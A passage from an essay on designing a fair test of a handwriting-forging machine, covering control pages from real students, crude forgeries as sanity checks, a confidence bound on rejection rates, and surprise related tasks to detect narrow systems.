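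The test also needs real students' pages as controls, to show how often teachers question genuine work. Each student would do the assignment by hand, and a coin toss would decide whether the teacher received that page or the machine's. Having 10% of its pages questioned would be an excellent result for the machine if teachers also questioned 10% of the real ones, but a poor result if they questioned none of the real ones.

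A few crude forgeries, with each letter drawn identically every time, could be used to check whether teachers were examining the handwriting closely, much as ELIZA was used in Jones and Bergen's experiments to check whether judges could spot a simple chatbot. If teachers accepted the crude forgeries too, fooling them would be little evidence of competence.

The number of pages matters as well. If teachers accept all of n machine-made pages, the highest rejection rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

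1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 14% for 20 pages and 3% for 100. The organisers should decide beforehand how much more often teachers may question the machine's pages than the real ones, so that a small test can't count as a pass just because it found no difference.

Even with all these conditions, the builders would know that the job was homework. To rule out a machine that can do only homework, the organisers could add a few unannounced related jobs, such as filling in a paper form from a phone message or copying a recipe onto a card in a grandparent's handwriting. A generally competent system should manage some of these without changes, while a homework machine would probably need its builders to modify it.
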